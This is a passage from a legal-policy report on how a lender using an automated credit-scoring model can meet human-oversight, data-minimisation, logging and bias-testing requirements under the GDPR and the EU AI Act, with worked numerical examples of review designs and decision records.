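Under Article 14(3) of the Act, oversight measures must be "commensurate" with the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use, and the five capacities apply "as appropriate and proportionate". One customer of the software company may let the model send refusals by itself, while another uses the score as one item in a loan officer's file. As the provider, the company has to plan for both uses of the same model. The first gives the model more autonomy and so calls for stronger measures, such as a delay before refusals take effect and an alarm when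 the refusal rate changes.

The Commission had already described possible oversight measures in its 2020 White Paper on AI. *Humans in the GDPR and AIA Governance of Automated and Algorithmic Systems* (Lazcoz and de Hert, 2022) sets out the White Paper's four examples. Only a person may reject an application for social security benefits. Software may reject a credit card application, but a person must be able to review the rejection. A driverless car has a stop button for use while it is moving. Its designers also make it stop by itself when visibility is too poor for its sensors. The credit card example is the closest to our lender, and there the Commission accepted review after the decision. The White Paper has no legal force, but it shows that the Commission did not think oversight always required a person to approve each decision.

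The final Act sets a fixed rule of this kind only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it.

Article 14(2) limits how far a provider can rely on overseers. It aims oversight in particular at risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, including those on accuracy and data quality. This suggests the software company should first correct the errors it knows how to correct, instead of leaving them for reviewers to find. Article 14(2) also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse. A company that sells a scoring model to lenders with thousands of applications can foresee that some staff will confirm every score, and its oversight measures should allow for that.

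### What the deployer must do

Article 26, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, sets out the deployer's duties. Paragraph 2 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not define support, but for the lender's reviewers it should include enough time to examine a file.

Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that both laws specify too little about the quality of the people involved. Organisations may meet the formal requirement with reviewers who lack knowledge, bring their own prejudices or trust the system too much. Levitina proposes that organisations set skill and performance standards and assess reviewers against them. The criticism applies more strongly to the GDPR, whose text contains no requirements for the reviewer. The AI Act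 requires competence, training and authority, though it doesn't specify how much of each is necessary.

Under paragraph 5, deployers must also monitor the system on the basis of the instructions for use. If they have reason to think that following those instructions could create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authority, and suspend use. Financial institutions that are subject to governance requirements under EU financial services law fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with those requirements. If our lender is such an institution, it can rely on its existing procedures for monitoring, but it must still assign competent people to oversee the model.

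Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act leaves a large gap because providers must specify oversight measures, but deployers "are not required to implement those measures in practice". If so, the lender could buy a system with excellent oversight instructions and ignore them. They argue that the deployer's duty to follow instructions is general and doesn't clearly extend to complex oversight mechanisms. They read the monitoring duty as requiring deployers only to observe the system and suspend its use if a risk arises. In their view, deployers' only explicit oversight duty is to assign competent people.

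Article 26 does not support a claim this broad. Paragraph 1 requires deployers to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure that they use the system in accordance with its instructions. Article 13 requires those instructions to include the human oversight measures, so a lender that skips the measures is not using the system as instructed. Paragraph 3 preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". This lets the lender choose who does the work and when, but the wording suggests that the lender must still do it. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change the duties in paragraphs 1 and 2.

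Apart from the duty to assign competent people, Article 26 sets no minimum level of oversight that applies regardless of the provider's instructions. If a software company tells customers only to "ensure appropriate review", a lender using its product has little else to implement. The company has a commercial reason to keep its instructions vague, because demanding ones make the product more expensive to use. But it also takes a legal risk, since vague measures may not make effective oversight possible under Article 14. A careful buyer should treat vague instructions as a warning about the product.

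### Approving decisions and correcting them

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish required approval from a power to override by the person's causal role in the decision. In a constitutive arrangement, usually called "human in the loop", the process cannot produce an effective decision without the person's contribution. In a corrective arrangement, or "human on the loop", the process produces decisions by default, but the person can prevent, change or override them.

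If the lender's refusal letters wait until a loan officer clicks "approve", the officer's approval is required, even if the click is pure routine. If the letters go out at six o'clock unless the officer stops them, the officer has only a power to override. A widely used scale of automation, published by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens in 2000, puts these arrangements on neighbouring levels, with the computer having slightly more authority in the second. Baum and Laux argue that the difference is one of kind, because the person's role changes. When the officer is off sick, no refusals go out if approval is required, but all of them go out if the officer only has a power to override.

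The human's role depends on which process one looks at. In one of Baum and Laux's examples, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, chooses its own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency faster than any driver could intervene. The lender can likewise require approval for some refusals and let others take effect by default.

A person in a corrective role can act at three different times:

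- During operation ("synchronous"), the person can intervene before a decision takes effect. Holding refusal letters overnight so that staff can stop some of them counts as this, despite the delay.
- Afterwards ("asynchronous"), the person reviews past decisions and changes how the system will behave in future. The lender might check last month's refusals and adjust the cut-off score.
- In advance ("anticipatory"), the person sets limits on what the system may do, and revises them in the light of experience. The lender might bar the model from refusing anyone whose application has missing data.

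In Baum and Laux's scheme, only intervention during operation can change an individual decision. The safeguard in Article 22(3) GDPR has no obvious place in that scheme, because it has a person reconsider a single refusal that has already taken effect. Lazcoz and de Hert call this "human out of the loop" and treat it as a second-step review of the automated decision. It can fit the scheme if one treats the applicant's request as the start of a new decision, for which the reviewer's contribution is necessary.

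Baum and Laux define a human overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor the system and intervene when necessary, in order to substantially reduce the risks the AI causes. Merely having a switch is not enough. They conclude that oversight is always a corrective role. A loan officer who has to approve each refusal is part of the process, and someone outside that process has to oversee it.

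The AI Act does not separate oversight from intervention as cleanly as Baum and Laux do. Its rule on biometric identification makes approval by two people an oversight measure, and Article 14(4)(b) covers overseers who deal with recommendations for decisions that people take. This doesn't refute Baum and Laux's scheme, because they say they are not trying to explain the Act's own terms. But a lender should not assume that an approving officer cannot be an overseer under Article 14.

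The same person can hold both roles, but Baum and Laux's practical concern still applies, because someone who spends all day operating a process may lack the distance to criticise it. They suggest having other people review overall patterns, and designing the system to show where the operator's judgement departs from an independent benchmark. They also distinguish people who form their own judgement alongside a system from people whose judgement the system has shaped. In their example, an intensive care clinician has worked with an early-warning system for so long that its predictions affect the clinician's own sense of which patients are in danger. The clinician can still override the system, but is a weaker check on it. The same could happen to a loan officer who has never assessed an applicant without seeing the score first.

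### When oversight is effective

Neither law defines effective oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) takes the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derives from it four conditions that the overseer must meet.

The overseer needs causal power, meaning the power to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. How much is enough depends on the context. A factory robot may need a stop button, while for software that assesses university applications it may be enough that the overseer can disregard a recommendation and report problems to the provider. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-options" for options that give the overseer no such power, such as a broken stop button or a setting in which nobody acts on what the overseer does.

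Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognize a risk and which action would reduce it. The knowledge need not be perfect. For example, a loan officer has to know that a missed payment in the file might belong to someone else with the applicant's name, but doesn't have to understand the model's mathematics.

Self-control is the freedom to choose an action and carry it out. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone supervising a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's attention drifts. The supervisor has working controls and good information but will still miss an emergency. Fatigue or a manager's threats could have a similar effect at the lender.

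The last condition is fitting intentions, meaning that the overseer must want to reduce the risk. An officer who wants to go home early, or whose bonus depends on confirming the model's recommendations, may meet the other conditions and still approve everything.

Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, and that an effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. If so, organisations cannot fairly use reviewers to absorb blame for errors the reviewers were in no position to recognise. A lender's clerk who confirms 200 refusals a day, for example, may have neither the time nor the information to recognise the wrong ones.

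Of these conditions, Article 14(4) best covers access to information and the power to intervene, both of which a provider can largely build into software. It addresses self-control only through awareness of automation bias. Neither Article 14(4) nor Article 26(2) mentions the overseers' intentions, which depend mostly on the deployer because it hires the overseers and sets their targets.

The four conditions are better for finding out why oversight fails than for proving that it works. Knowledge is "sufficient" if it is enough to reduce the risk, and often only the results show whether it was. Bauer adds that outsiders can verify that an organisation assigned and trained someone, but not whether that person can catch errors.

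### Four designs for the lender

The table combines the distinction between approving and correcting with whether the overseer has a real capacity to judge. "Real capacity" means that the overseer meets all four of Sterz and colleagues' conditions. The requirements in the last column apply to the lender's model from 2 December 2027, unless it is exempt as an older system.

| Design | Article 22 GDPR | Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act |
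|---|---|---|
| **Required approval with real capacity.** Staff examine every refusal for 20 minutes before it takes effect. | Satisfied. A person decides, so the refusals are not solely automated. | Satisfied, if someone can also monitor the model as a whole and stop it. |
| **Required approval without real capacity.** A clerk confirms 200 refusals a day. | The approval does not count. The refusals are still solely automated and need an exception and safeguards. | Not satisfied. The clerk cannot oversee the model effectively. |
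| **Power to override with real capacity.** Refusals take effect by default. Prepared staff monitor them, examine some and can stop any of them. | Satisfied only if an exception covers the refusals nobody examined and the safeguards are in place. | Satisfied. |
| **Power to override without real capacity.** Refusals take effect by default. Staff have a button but no time or information to use it well. | Satisfied only if an exception applies and other, competent staff provide human intervention on request. | Not satisfied. The button is a pseudo-option. |

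Under the AI Act, the result depends mainly on capacity. The provider is in breach if the software is at fault, and the lender is in breach if the staffing is. Under the GDPR, the result depends on both capacity and the type of arrangement.

Careful review of each decision can also fall short of the AI Act's requirements. If 20 officers each examine their own files thoroughly but nobody sees the totals, they may not notice that the model has begun refusing twice as many applicants from one town. The lender would comply with Article 22 of the GDPR in every case and still lack the monitoring that Article 14(4)(a) of the AI Act requires.

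### Whether a power to override can protect people better

The easiest way to satisfy both the GDPR and the AI Act is to require staff to approve every refusal and give them enough time to examine each one, but the lender has only a third of the staff hours it would need to examine all 3,000 refusals. If no refusal can go out without approval, the backlog will grow by 2,000 applicants a month, and managers will be tempted to clear it by telling staff to work faster. Staff would then approve refusals without properly examining them, which the requirement was meant to prevent.

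Baum and Laux argue that a well-prepared power to override may protect people better than approval of this kind. Staff who don't have to approve every case can spend their time where it is most useful. Suppose half of the lender's 300 wrong refusals have a single cause, such as the model ignoring income from a second job. Staff examine 100 refusals picked at random and find on average ten wrong ones, five of them with this fault. An overseer who notices the pattern can hold all refusals of applicants with two jobs until the software company corrects the model and rescores them, which fixes 150 errors. In the remaining 300 hours, staff can examine another 900 refusals and find on average about 47 of the other errors. Including the five other errors from the first sample, the lender corrects about 200 of the 300, compared with 100 if staff examined 1,000 random refusals without looking for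 a pattern.

The example assumes that the errors have a common cause, that somebody spots it, and that the correction takes up no staff time. If the 300 errors have unrelated causes, the advantage disappears. Officers who approve refusals could also find the pattern if someone collected their findings. The gain therefore comes from monitoring the whole system, and a power to override helps mainly by leaving time for that monitoring.

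There are good reasons to prefer approval in some settings. Baum and Laux acknowledge that a corrective role can be harder to perform, because it requires constant attention without the engagement that comes from taking part. They cite Bainbridge's 1983 observation, in "Ironies of Automation", that automation often leaves people with more demanding tasks and less practice at them. Also, when an overseer with the power to override misses an error, the wrong decision takes effect by default. This is a greater problem for irreversible decisions than for a loan refusal, which the lender can usually correct within days.

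The main legal objection is that none of this changes Article 22. However well the lender monitors its model, a refusal that nobody examined is a solely automated decision. An overseer who watched that day's totals did not consider the applicant's circumstances. Baum and Laux's own analysis supports this objection, since they argue that watching without intervening makes no causal difference to the individual output. A refusal is probably not solely automated if an officer with the power to stop it examines the file properly and lets it stand, because a competent person has then considered that case.

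Baum and Laux contrast Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires oversight to be effective, with the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, which they think a perfunctory human check can satisfy. That is a fair reading of the wording, but the 2018 guidelines and the Uber ruling are stricter, and since the SCHUFA ruling the score itself may count as the decision. The lender therefore cannot satisfy Article 22 with empty approvals or treat an effective power to override as a substitute for complying with it.

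The lender can combine the two arrangements. Staff examine as many refusals as they properly can before these take effect. The rest take effect by default, if an exception allows it, and the lender reserves staff time for applicants who ask for human intervention. Prepared overseers monitor all the refusals and can halt them. If the lender picks some of the examined cases at random and records what staff find, it can also use those cases to estimate the model's error rate. The combination depends on an exception. If none applies, the lender has to hire more staff or refuse fewer people by machine.

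### Human intervention as part of accountability

Lazcoz and de Hert think it is too narrow to treat human intervention under the GDPR as something the lender owes to each applicant, as this report has done so far. Authorities rarely enforced Article 22's predecessor, Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, and organisations easily circumvented it. Applicants are badly placed to enforce the rule better, because the GDPR gives them no specific right to learn about the employee whose involvement kept a decision outside Article 22. They can therefore hardly judge whether that employee did anything.

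Lazcoz and de Hert would therefore treat human intervention as part of the controller's accountability. Article 5(2) GDPR makes the controller responsible for complying with the data protection principles and requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance. In the Commission's preparatory work for the 1995 Directive, they find two reasons for involving people: affected people should be able to contest decisions, and organisations should not lose control over decisions they are responsible for. They consider the second more important. On this view, the lender needs competent reviewers even if no applicant ever complains, and must check whether they make a difference.

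They argue that human intervention "will not work without human governance", in which they give the data protection impact assessment a central role. The controller should use the assessment to evaluate human intervention before introducing it and throughout the system's life. They also argue that authorities can enforce the duty. In June 2021 the Italian data protection authority fined the food delivery platform Foodinho €2.6 million. Among other violations, the company had not put the Article 22(3) safeguards in place for automated decisions about its riders.

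Article 26(9) of the final AI Act keeps the link that Lazcoz and de Hert relied on when they wrote about the Commission's 2021 proposal. Deployers must use the information that the provider supplies under Article 13 when they carry out a data protection impact assessment. The lender's assessment therefore puts the provider's assumptions about staffing next to the lender's own resources, and an authority that reads it can ask what happens to the refusals that nobody has time to examine.

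An impact assessment can also become mere paperwork. Levitina warns of "compliance washing", in which organisations protect their legal position more than the people affected. Levitina proposes that the assessment cover the reviewers' performance, and that organisations be required to tell people in every case that they use automated decision-making and how much of the decision a person made. An applicant who learned that nobody had examined the file would have a much clearer reason to ask for human intervention than one who received only a refusal.

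## Data choices: what the overseer can see and what the system records

A reviewer can catch a wrongly refused loan only if the file contains the fact that makes the refusal wrong, and the lender can later prove that someone reviewed the file only if it kept a record of the review. Both are reasons to collect more personal data and keep it longer. Two GDPR principles seem to require the opposite. Data minimisation limits personal data to what the purpose requires, and storage limitation restricts how long an organisation may keep it in a form that identifies people. Fazlioglu sees tension and even inconsistency between the GDPR and the AI Act in some places, and oversight data looks like an obvious example.

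### Whether the two laws conflict over data

Overseers do need more information than the model, as the claim of a conflict assumes, but much of it is not about applicants. They need to know how the model works, how often it is wrong and whether its refusal rate has changed, and they can learn this from a manual and monthly totals. Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026), in *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, divided Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act into 87 requirements and found that most concern processes and documentation. An organisation can meet many of those with little data about any individual. The personal data overseers need are the facts of each case and the history of the decision.

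The claim is also wrong to assume that the GDPR requires organisations to hold as little personal data as possible. Article 5(1)(c) requires data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for their purpose, and "adequate" sets a lower limit. If the lender's purpose is to examine refusals properly, a file with too little data to reveal a mistake is inadequate. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) also measure minimisation against the purpose, although they deal with a very different activity, the collection of training data from websites. Article 5(1)(e), on storage limitation, likewise ties the storage period to the purpose and sets no fixed length.

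Article 26(4) of the AI Act requires a deployer that controls the input data to ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. The Act does not require the deployer to use as much data as possible.

A smaller conflict remains because "oversight" is a broad purpose, and a lender could keep everything on the grounds that any fact might one day help a reviewer. The AI Act does not support that argument. Article 2(7) applies data protection law to personal data that organisations process in connection with the Act's own duties (consolidated text published by the law firm Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), so the lender must be able to explain what each item is for. This is easy for most of a case file, but harder for old logs, records of how reviewers work, and sensitive data in bias tests.

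### A case file with facts the model does not use

Reviewers who see only the model's inputs cannot discover what it left out, even if they repeat its reasoning. Suppose again that the model does not count income from second jobs, and that this causes half of the 300 wrong refusals. Reviewers who examine 1,000 refusals at random will see about 100 wrong ones. If the file records second jobs, they can recognise all 100. If it shows only the model's inputs, about 50 will look correct, however long reviewers spend on each case.

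The lender can wait until a refusal enters the review queue before asking for the extra facts. It would then collect payslips and employment contracts from at most 1,000 people a month, all of whom may benefit from sending them. If it demanded these documents from all 10,000 applicants, nobody would read most of them. However, applicants may take days to answer, and some never will. A sensible compromise is to show reviewers the full application form and credit report, which the lender already holds, and let them request a specific document if a question remains open.

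The lender can test each item by asking whether it could change a reviewer's decision under the lender's own criteria. For example, income from a second job could change the decision, but an applicant's hobbies could not. If reviewers have requested a certain document in 500 cases and it never changed a decision, the lender should stop asking for it.

A lender needs a specific reason to include data that an applicant provided for other purposes in a loan reviewer's file, even if it already holds the data. Insurance claims or years of card payments, for example, could reveal an illness or a religion. Likewise, if the lender collects payslips for a review and later adds them to a training set, that is a new use, which it needs to justify separately.

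### Sources and versions, so that a correction reaches the decision

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and Article 16 gives people the right to have wrong data corrected. But correcting a database entry does little for an applicant who has already been refused unless a person or some software connects the correction with the refusal.

To make that possible, the lender stores each fact with its source, arrival date and version number, and each decision record lists the versions used. Suppose a credit agency reports a missed payment on 2 March and the model recommends a refusal on 3 March. On 20 March, the agency discovers that the payment belonged to someone else with the same name. The lender stores the corrected entry as version 2. Its software then searches for decisions that relied on version 1, finds the refusal and has the model score the application again.

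The lender should run the model twice. Running the 3 March version on the corrected facts shows whether the original recommendation would have been different, which the lender needs to know if the applicant complains. Running the current version on current facts shows what the model would recommend now. These results can differ if the software company has updated the model, so the lender needs continued access to old versions. If the new score leads to another refusal that nobody examines, the lender has made a second solely automated decision. Such a case should go into the review queue, because the lender already knows that something was wrong with the file.

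*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) calls an auditable chain of this kind "decision-action lineage". It runs from the source data through the decision to its effects, with a minimum set of fields at each stage. The appliedAI Institute's engineering guidance on Article 12 of the AI Act applies a similar idea to the model's own data. It suggests giving the training and reference data sets unique identifiers so that engineers can trace unwanted behaviour back to them.

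With versioning, the lender keeps a value it knows to be wrong. It remains true that the lender relied on a missed payment on 3 March, although keeping the value seems to violate the accuracy principle. The lender should mark the old value as superseded, prevent the model from using it in new decisions, and keep it only in the decision record. It doesn't need to keep the agency's whole report, because the values that the model or the reviewer used are enough to repeat the decision. A link to the agency's database would not be enough, because the database changes.

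### Test data that reveal errors by group

Article 10 of the AI Act covers the data that providers use to train, validate and test high-risk systems. Under the amended text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 10*, these data must fit the system's purpose, represent the relevant people well enough, and contain as few errors and gaps as possible. They must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups on whom deployers will use the system, and reflect where and in what setting they will use it. Providers must examine the data's origin, check for bias and identify gaps. If a system does not learn from data, these rules apply only to the test data.

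Overseers need error rates for each group because an overall rate can hide where the errors are. Suppose 600 of the lender's 3,000 refusals concern people with short credit histories, and 150 of these are wrong. Another 150 of the other 2,400 are also wrong. The overall error rate is 10%, but it is 25% for people with short histories and about 6% for everyone else. Staff who know this can examine all 600 short-history refusals, which takes 200 hours, and use the remaining 133 hours for 400 of the others. If they recognise every wrong refusal they examine, they find about 175, compared with 100 in a random sample of 1,000.

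The software company's test results may not hold for the lender's customers, so the lender needs its own test data. Staff can find wrong refusals by examining a random sample of refused applications, because a good file lets them establish whether the applicant met the lender's own criteria. Repayment records cannot reveal these errors, because refused applicants have no loan to repay.

Measuring error rates for small groups takes a long time. If a group makes up 1% of refusals, a random monthly sample of 1,000 contains about ten of its members, and a single error changes the group's error rate by ten percentage points. Even after a year, the lender has only about 120 cases, so it has a good reason to keep the findings for longer than the case files. It needs only the group, the month and the result, which it can store as totals. If the groups are large enough that nobody could recognise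 an individual, the totals are anonymous and the GDPR does not apply to them.

Article 10(2)(f) emphasises outputs that influence later inputs. If the lender labels every refused applicant as a bad risk and the software company retrains the model on those labels, the new model will learn the old one's mistakes. The training and test data should therefore include refusals that reviewers reversed, labelled with the corrected result.

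### When an organisation may use sensitive data to detect bias

The lender can compare error rates by age, sex or length of credit history under the ordinary rules of the GDPR. Data on ethnic origin, religion and health fall into special categories, which Article 9 prohibits the lender from using unless an exception applies. Here oversight conflicts with data protection, because nobody can check whether a model wrongly refuses members of an ethnic minority more often without some information about who belongs to it.

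Article 10(5) of the original AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to use special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Digital Omnibus on AI replaced that paragraph with a broader permission in a new Article 4a. The recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) explain that deployers can cause harmful bias too, and that it can arise in systems that are not high-risk. Article 4a belongs to a chapter of the Act that already applies, so the lender and the software company can rely on it now, more than a year before the duties in Article 10 begin.

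The Commission's proposal had weakened the standard, requiring use of the data to be "necessary" for providers of high-risk systems and "necessary and proportionate" for everyone else. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supported the broader permission in principle but recommended strict necessity for all providers and deployers. They also wanted the legislators to clarify whether the new article obliged anyone to test for bias.

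The legislators followed both recommendations. The final text, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, requires strict necessity in both of its paragraphs. Paragraph 2, which covers deployers of high-risk systems as well as providers and deployers of other systems, expressly creates no duty to look for bias. It is limited to biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Anyone who relies on Article 4a must meet six conditions:

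- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit re-use of the data and protect them, for example through pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes).
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, and the organisation controls and documents that access.
- No other party receives the data or can access them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
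- Its records explain why it strictly needed these data and why others would not do.

The lender should therefore try less intrusive tests first. For example, it could have the model score pairs of synthetic applications that differ only in place of birth. If such tests cannot show how the model treats real applicants, the lender could ask a sample of them to state their ethnic origin voluntarily. The restriction also covers inferred facts, so the lender cannot avoid it by guessing origin from surnames.

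The rule against sharing creates a problem because the lender holds the applicants' data but needs the software company's expertise. As worded, Article 4a prevents the lender from sending the company a file containing people's ethnic origins. But the company can supply a test program that the lender runs on its own computers, and receive only the error rate for each group.

Design cannot fully solve the problem with deletion. Bias may return when the mix of applicants changes, after the lender has deleted the data that revealed it. The lender can keep the program and the totals, but to test for bias again it must collect new sensitive data and show again that it strictly needs them.

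Reviewers should never see these data, because Article 4a permits using them to find and correct bias, not to decide an individual application. The lender should store the data apart from the case files and give access only to the people who run the test. The EDPB and EDPS stress that data protection authorities are primarily responsible for supervising such use, so the lender can expect questions about it from the authority that already enforces Article 22.

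### Logs and how long to keep them

*Article 12*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring by the provider and the deployer. The Act lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, where logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

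No such list exists for credit scoring. A software company might comply with Article 12 by logging every score and malfunction but nothing about the reviewer. But under the GDPR, the lender has to show that a person really considered the refusal, which Uber failed to do in Amsterdam. So before buying a system, the lender should ask whether it can also record what the reviewer does.

Providers and deployers must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's intended purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, in particular data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, sets this rule for providers, and Article 26(6) sets it for deployers. Financial institutions with governance duties under EU financial services law must keep the logs with the documentation required by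 that law, which may mean keeping them longer. If the software company hosts the model, it alone may control the logs. Article 26(6) then does not oblige the lender to keep any, but the lender has no evidence unless its contract gives it access.

The AI Act's six-month retention period for logs is a minimum, and the GDPR's storage limitation principle limits how long they can be kept. From December 2027, the lender can rely on the AI Act to justify keeping logs for the first six months. Before that date, and for any longer period, it needs another reason, such as the time applicants have to bring a claim. The AI Act's exception for data protection law might allow a shorter period in some cases, but a lender would be unwise to delete whole logs early based on a general principle that specifies no period.

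What a log contains matters as much as how long it is kept. A lender's log can record the case number, the version of the model that scored the case and the time, while the applicant's name and income stay in the case file. Overseers can then monitor the refusal rate without learning who the applicants are. The log entry is still personal data as long as the lender can use the case number to identify the applicant, but it would do much less harm if it leaked.

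### One decision record for the lender

Proving that oversight takes place requires more than an organisation chart. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says the evidence includes the named reviewer, that person's authority to decide, the trigger for intervention and the route for escalating a case. The record below includes these details for a single application. It assumes that applicants have three years to bring a claim under national law and that no financial services rule requires longer storage.

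| Field | Purpose | Who has access | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case number, with dates of application and decision | Connects the entries and shows their order | Assigned reviewer, complaints staff, overseers of the model | 3 years |
| Facts the model used, with source, date and version | Allows the lender to repeat the decision after a correction | Assigned reviewer, complaints staff | 3 years |
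| Facts only the reviewer used | Shows what the reviewer added to the model's assessment | Assigned reviewer, complaints staff | Written note: 3 years. Copies of documents: 6 months |
| Model version and cut-off score | Allows the lender to repeat the decision and trace faults | Complaints staff, overseers of the model | 3 years |
| Score, recommendation, main reasons and any confidence estimate | Shows what the model told the reviewer, and helps staff explain the decision to the applicant | Assigned reviewer, complaints staff, overseers of the model | 3 years |
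| Whether a person examined the case before the decision, afterwards or not at all, and what triggered the examination | Shows whether the decision was solely automated | Complaints staff, data protection officer | 3 years |
| Reviewer's staff number, training and authority at the time | Shows that a competent person could change the result | Oversight manager, data protection officer | 3 years |
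| Reviewer's decision and reasons, and any escalation | Shows that the reviewer considered the case | Assigned reviewer, complaints staff, oversight manager | 3 years |
| Times at which the reviewer opened and closed the file | Shows whether the reviewer had enough time | Oversight manager | 6 months, then only monthly totals |
| Corrections, new scores and letters sent | Shows that a changed decision reached the applicant | Assigned reviewer, complaints staff | 3 years after the last entry |

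With 10,000 applications a month, the lender would hold 360,000 records after three years, compared with 60,000 if it deleted each one after six months. Most of the financial information in them would be about people who never complain. Deleting records sooner would reduce the damage from a leak, but would leave the lender and the applicant without evidence if a dispute arose in the third year. The lender can reduce the risk and keep the evidence by moving records after six months to an archive that only complaints staff and the data protection officer can open.

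Once the lender deletes the review times after six months, it can no longer prove how long a particular examination took and has to rely on the reviewer's written reasons, which it keeps for longer. If an applicant has complained by then, the lender should keep the times until the dispute ends.

### Logs that measure the overseers

Staff numbers, examination times and reversals are personal data about the lender's employees as well as evidence of oversight. The lender has good reason to look at them, because it must assign competent people to oversee the model, and without some record of a reviewer's work it cannot discover that the reviewer confirms everything. The records can also help it test whether its oversight works.

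They also make it easy to monitor productivity, which can damage the oversight they are meant to prove. Reviewers whose manager ranks them by cases per hour will work faster. If the manager counts minutes per case instead, they can leave files open while they do something else. And if every reversal leads to an awkward conversation, reviewers have a reason to agree with the model.

Replacing reviewers' names with codes gives them little protection in a small team. The lender's 333 hours a month amount to roughly two full-time reviewers, and any manager who knows them can tell whose figures are whose. Protection has to come from rules about who may see the data and how they may use it.

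Close monitoring isn't very informative either. A reviewer who examines 24 randomly chosen refusals a day will see 2.4 wrong ones on average. On about 8% of days, none of the 24 will be wrong, so even a reviewer who recognises every error will reverse nothing. Over 20 working days, that reviewer will examine 480 refusals and should reverse about 48. Someone who reverses only ten has probably missed many. Monthly totals are therefore more useful and less intrusive than daily reports, and the lender doesn't need keystroke logs or screen recordings.

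The AI Act contains little about these data. Article 26(7) requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace, but only if the workers will be "subject to" it. A credit model scores applicants, so a reviewer who uses it is not obviously subject to it. That changes if the lender buys an AI system to evaluate its reviewers, because Annex III also lists systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance as high-risk. Article 2(11) allows national laws and collective agreements to give workers more protection than the Act does, so the lender has to check those too.

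The GDPR applies in any case, so the lender must tell reviewers what it records about them and why. If software cut a reviewer's bonus based on the log alone, the reviewer would probably be the affected person in a solely automated decision, much like the factory worker in the AEPD's example.

A promise never to use the log against an individual would reassure staff, but the lender could not then act on a reviewer who never reads the files. It would be better to give the monthly figures to an oversight manager who does not set the reviewers' pay or targets. That manager asks the reviewer for an explanation, considers workload and training first, and involves the reviewer's line manager only if the pattern continues. Reviewers should be able to see their figures and comment on them.

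In June 2023, in a case about the Finnish bank Pankki S, the Court of Justice held that people can learn when and why a company's staff consulted their data. They normally cannot learn the names of employees who acted on the company's instructions, unless they need the names to exercise their rights effectively, and even then the employees' own rights must be taken into account. The lender can therefore usually tell an applicant that a trained reviewer examined the file on 3 March, and why, without naming that person.

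## Algorithm choices: interpretable models, confidence estimates and referral to a person

A complete file helps only if a reviewer reads it, and the lender's staff can properly examine only 1,000 of the 3,000 refusals. The choice of algorithm affects whether reviewers can follow how the model reached a recommendation. It can also determine which refusals they see, which matters more for the lender.

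### Readable models and explanations added afterwards

An interpretable model uses a calculation that a person can follow from start to finish. Lenders have long used scorecards, which add points for income and years in the same job, subtract points for missed payments, and recommend refusal below a fixed total. A reviewer can redo the sum by hand. Anyone who reads the scorecard can also see if it counts salary but not income from a second job.

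Many newer models combine hundreds of inputs in ways that even their developers cannot follow. Developers therefore use separate methods to explain an output after the model has produced it. Feature attribution divides a score among the inputs. A reviewer might read that a low salary took 14 points off an applicant's score and a missed payment took off nine. SHAP, one attribution method, averages how much the score changes when an input joins different combinations of the others. LIME, another, makes many slightly altered copies of a case and fits a simple model to the scores they receive. A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the recommendation, such as an extra €200 of monthly income.

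Feature attribution covers only the inputs the model uses, so it will not list a person's second job if the model ignores it. A counterfactual may be more useful here. If it shows that €200 more income would have changed the decision, and the file lists a second job that pays €300, the reviewer has found the mistake.

Explanation methods can also contradict each other. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* examined how critical care clinicians in Australia respond when different methods explain the same prediction differently. A scorecard avoids this problem because its points are the calculation itself.

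According to the EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), reviewers often have no natural baseline for judging a credit score, so readable models such as decision trees have a clear advantage. The EDPS considers SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals practical aids for more complex models but not full replacements for readable ones. This is technical advice, and neither the GDPR nor the AI Act requires a readable model. Article 14(4)(c) of the AI Act requires only that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly.

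### Experiments on explanations

One reason to explain a recommendation is to help people notice when it is wrong. But in most experiments, explanations have made people more likely to follow a recommendation whether or not it was right.

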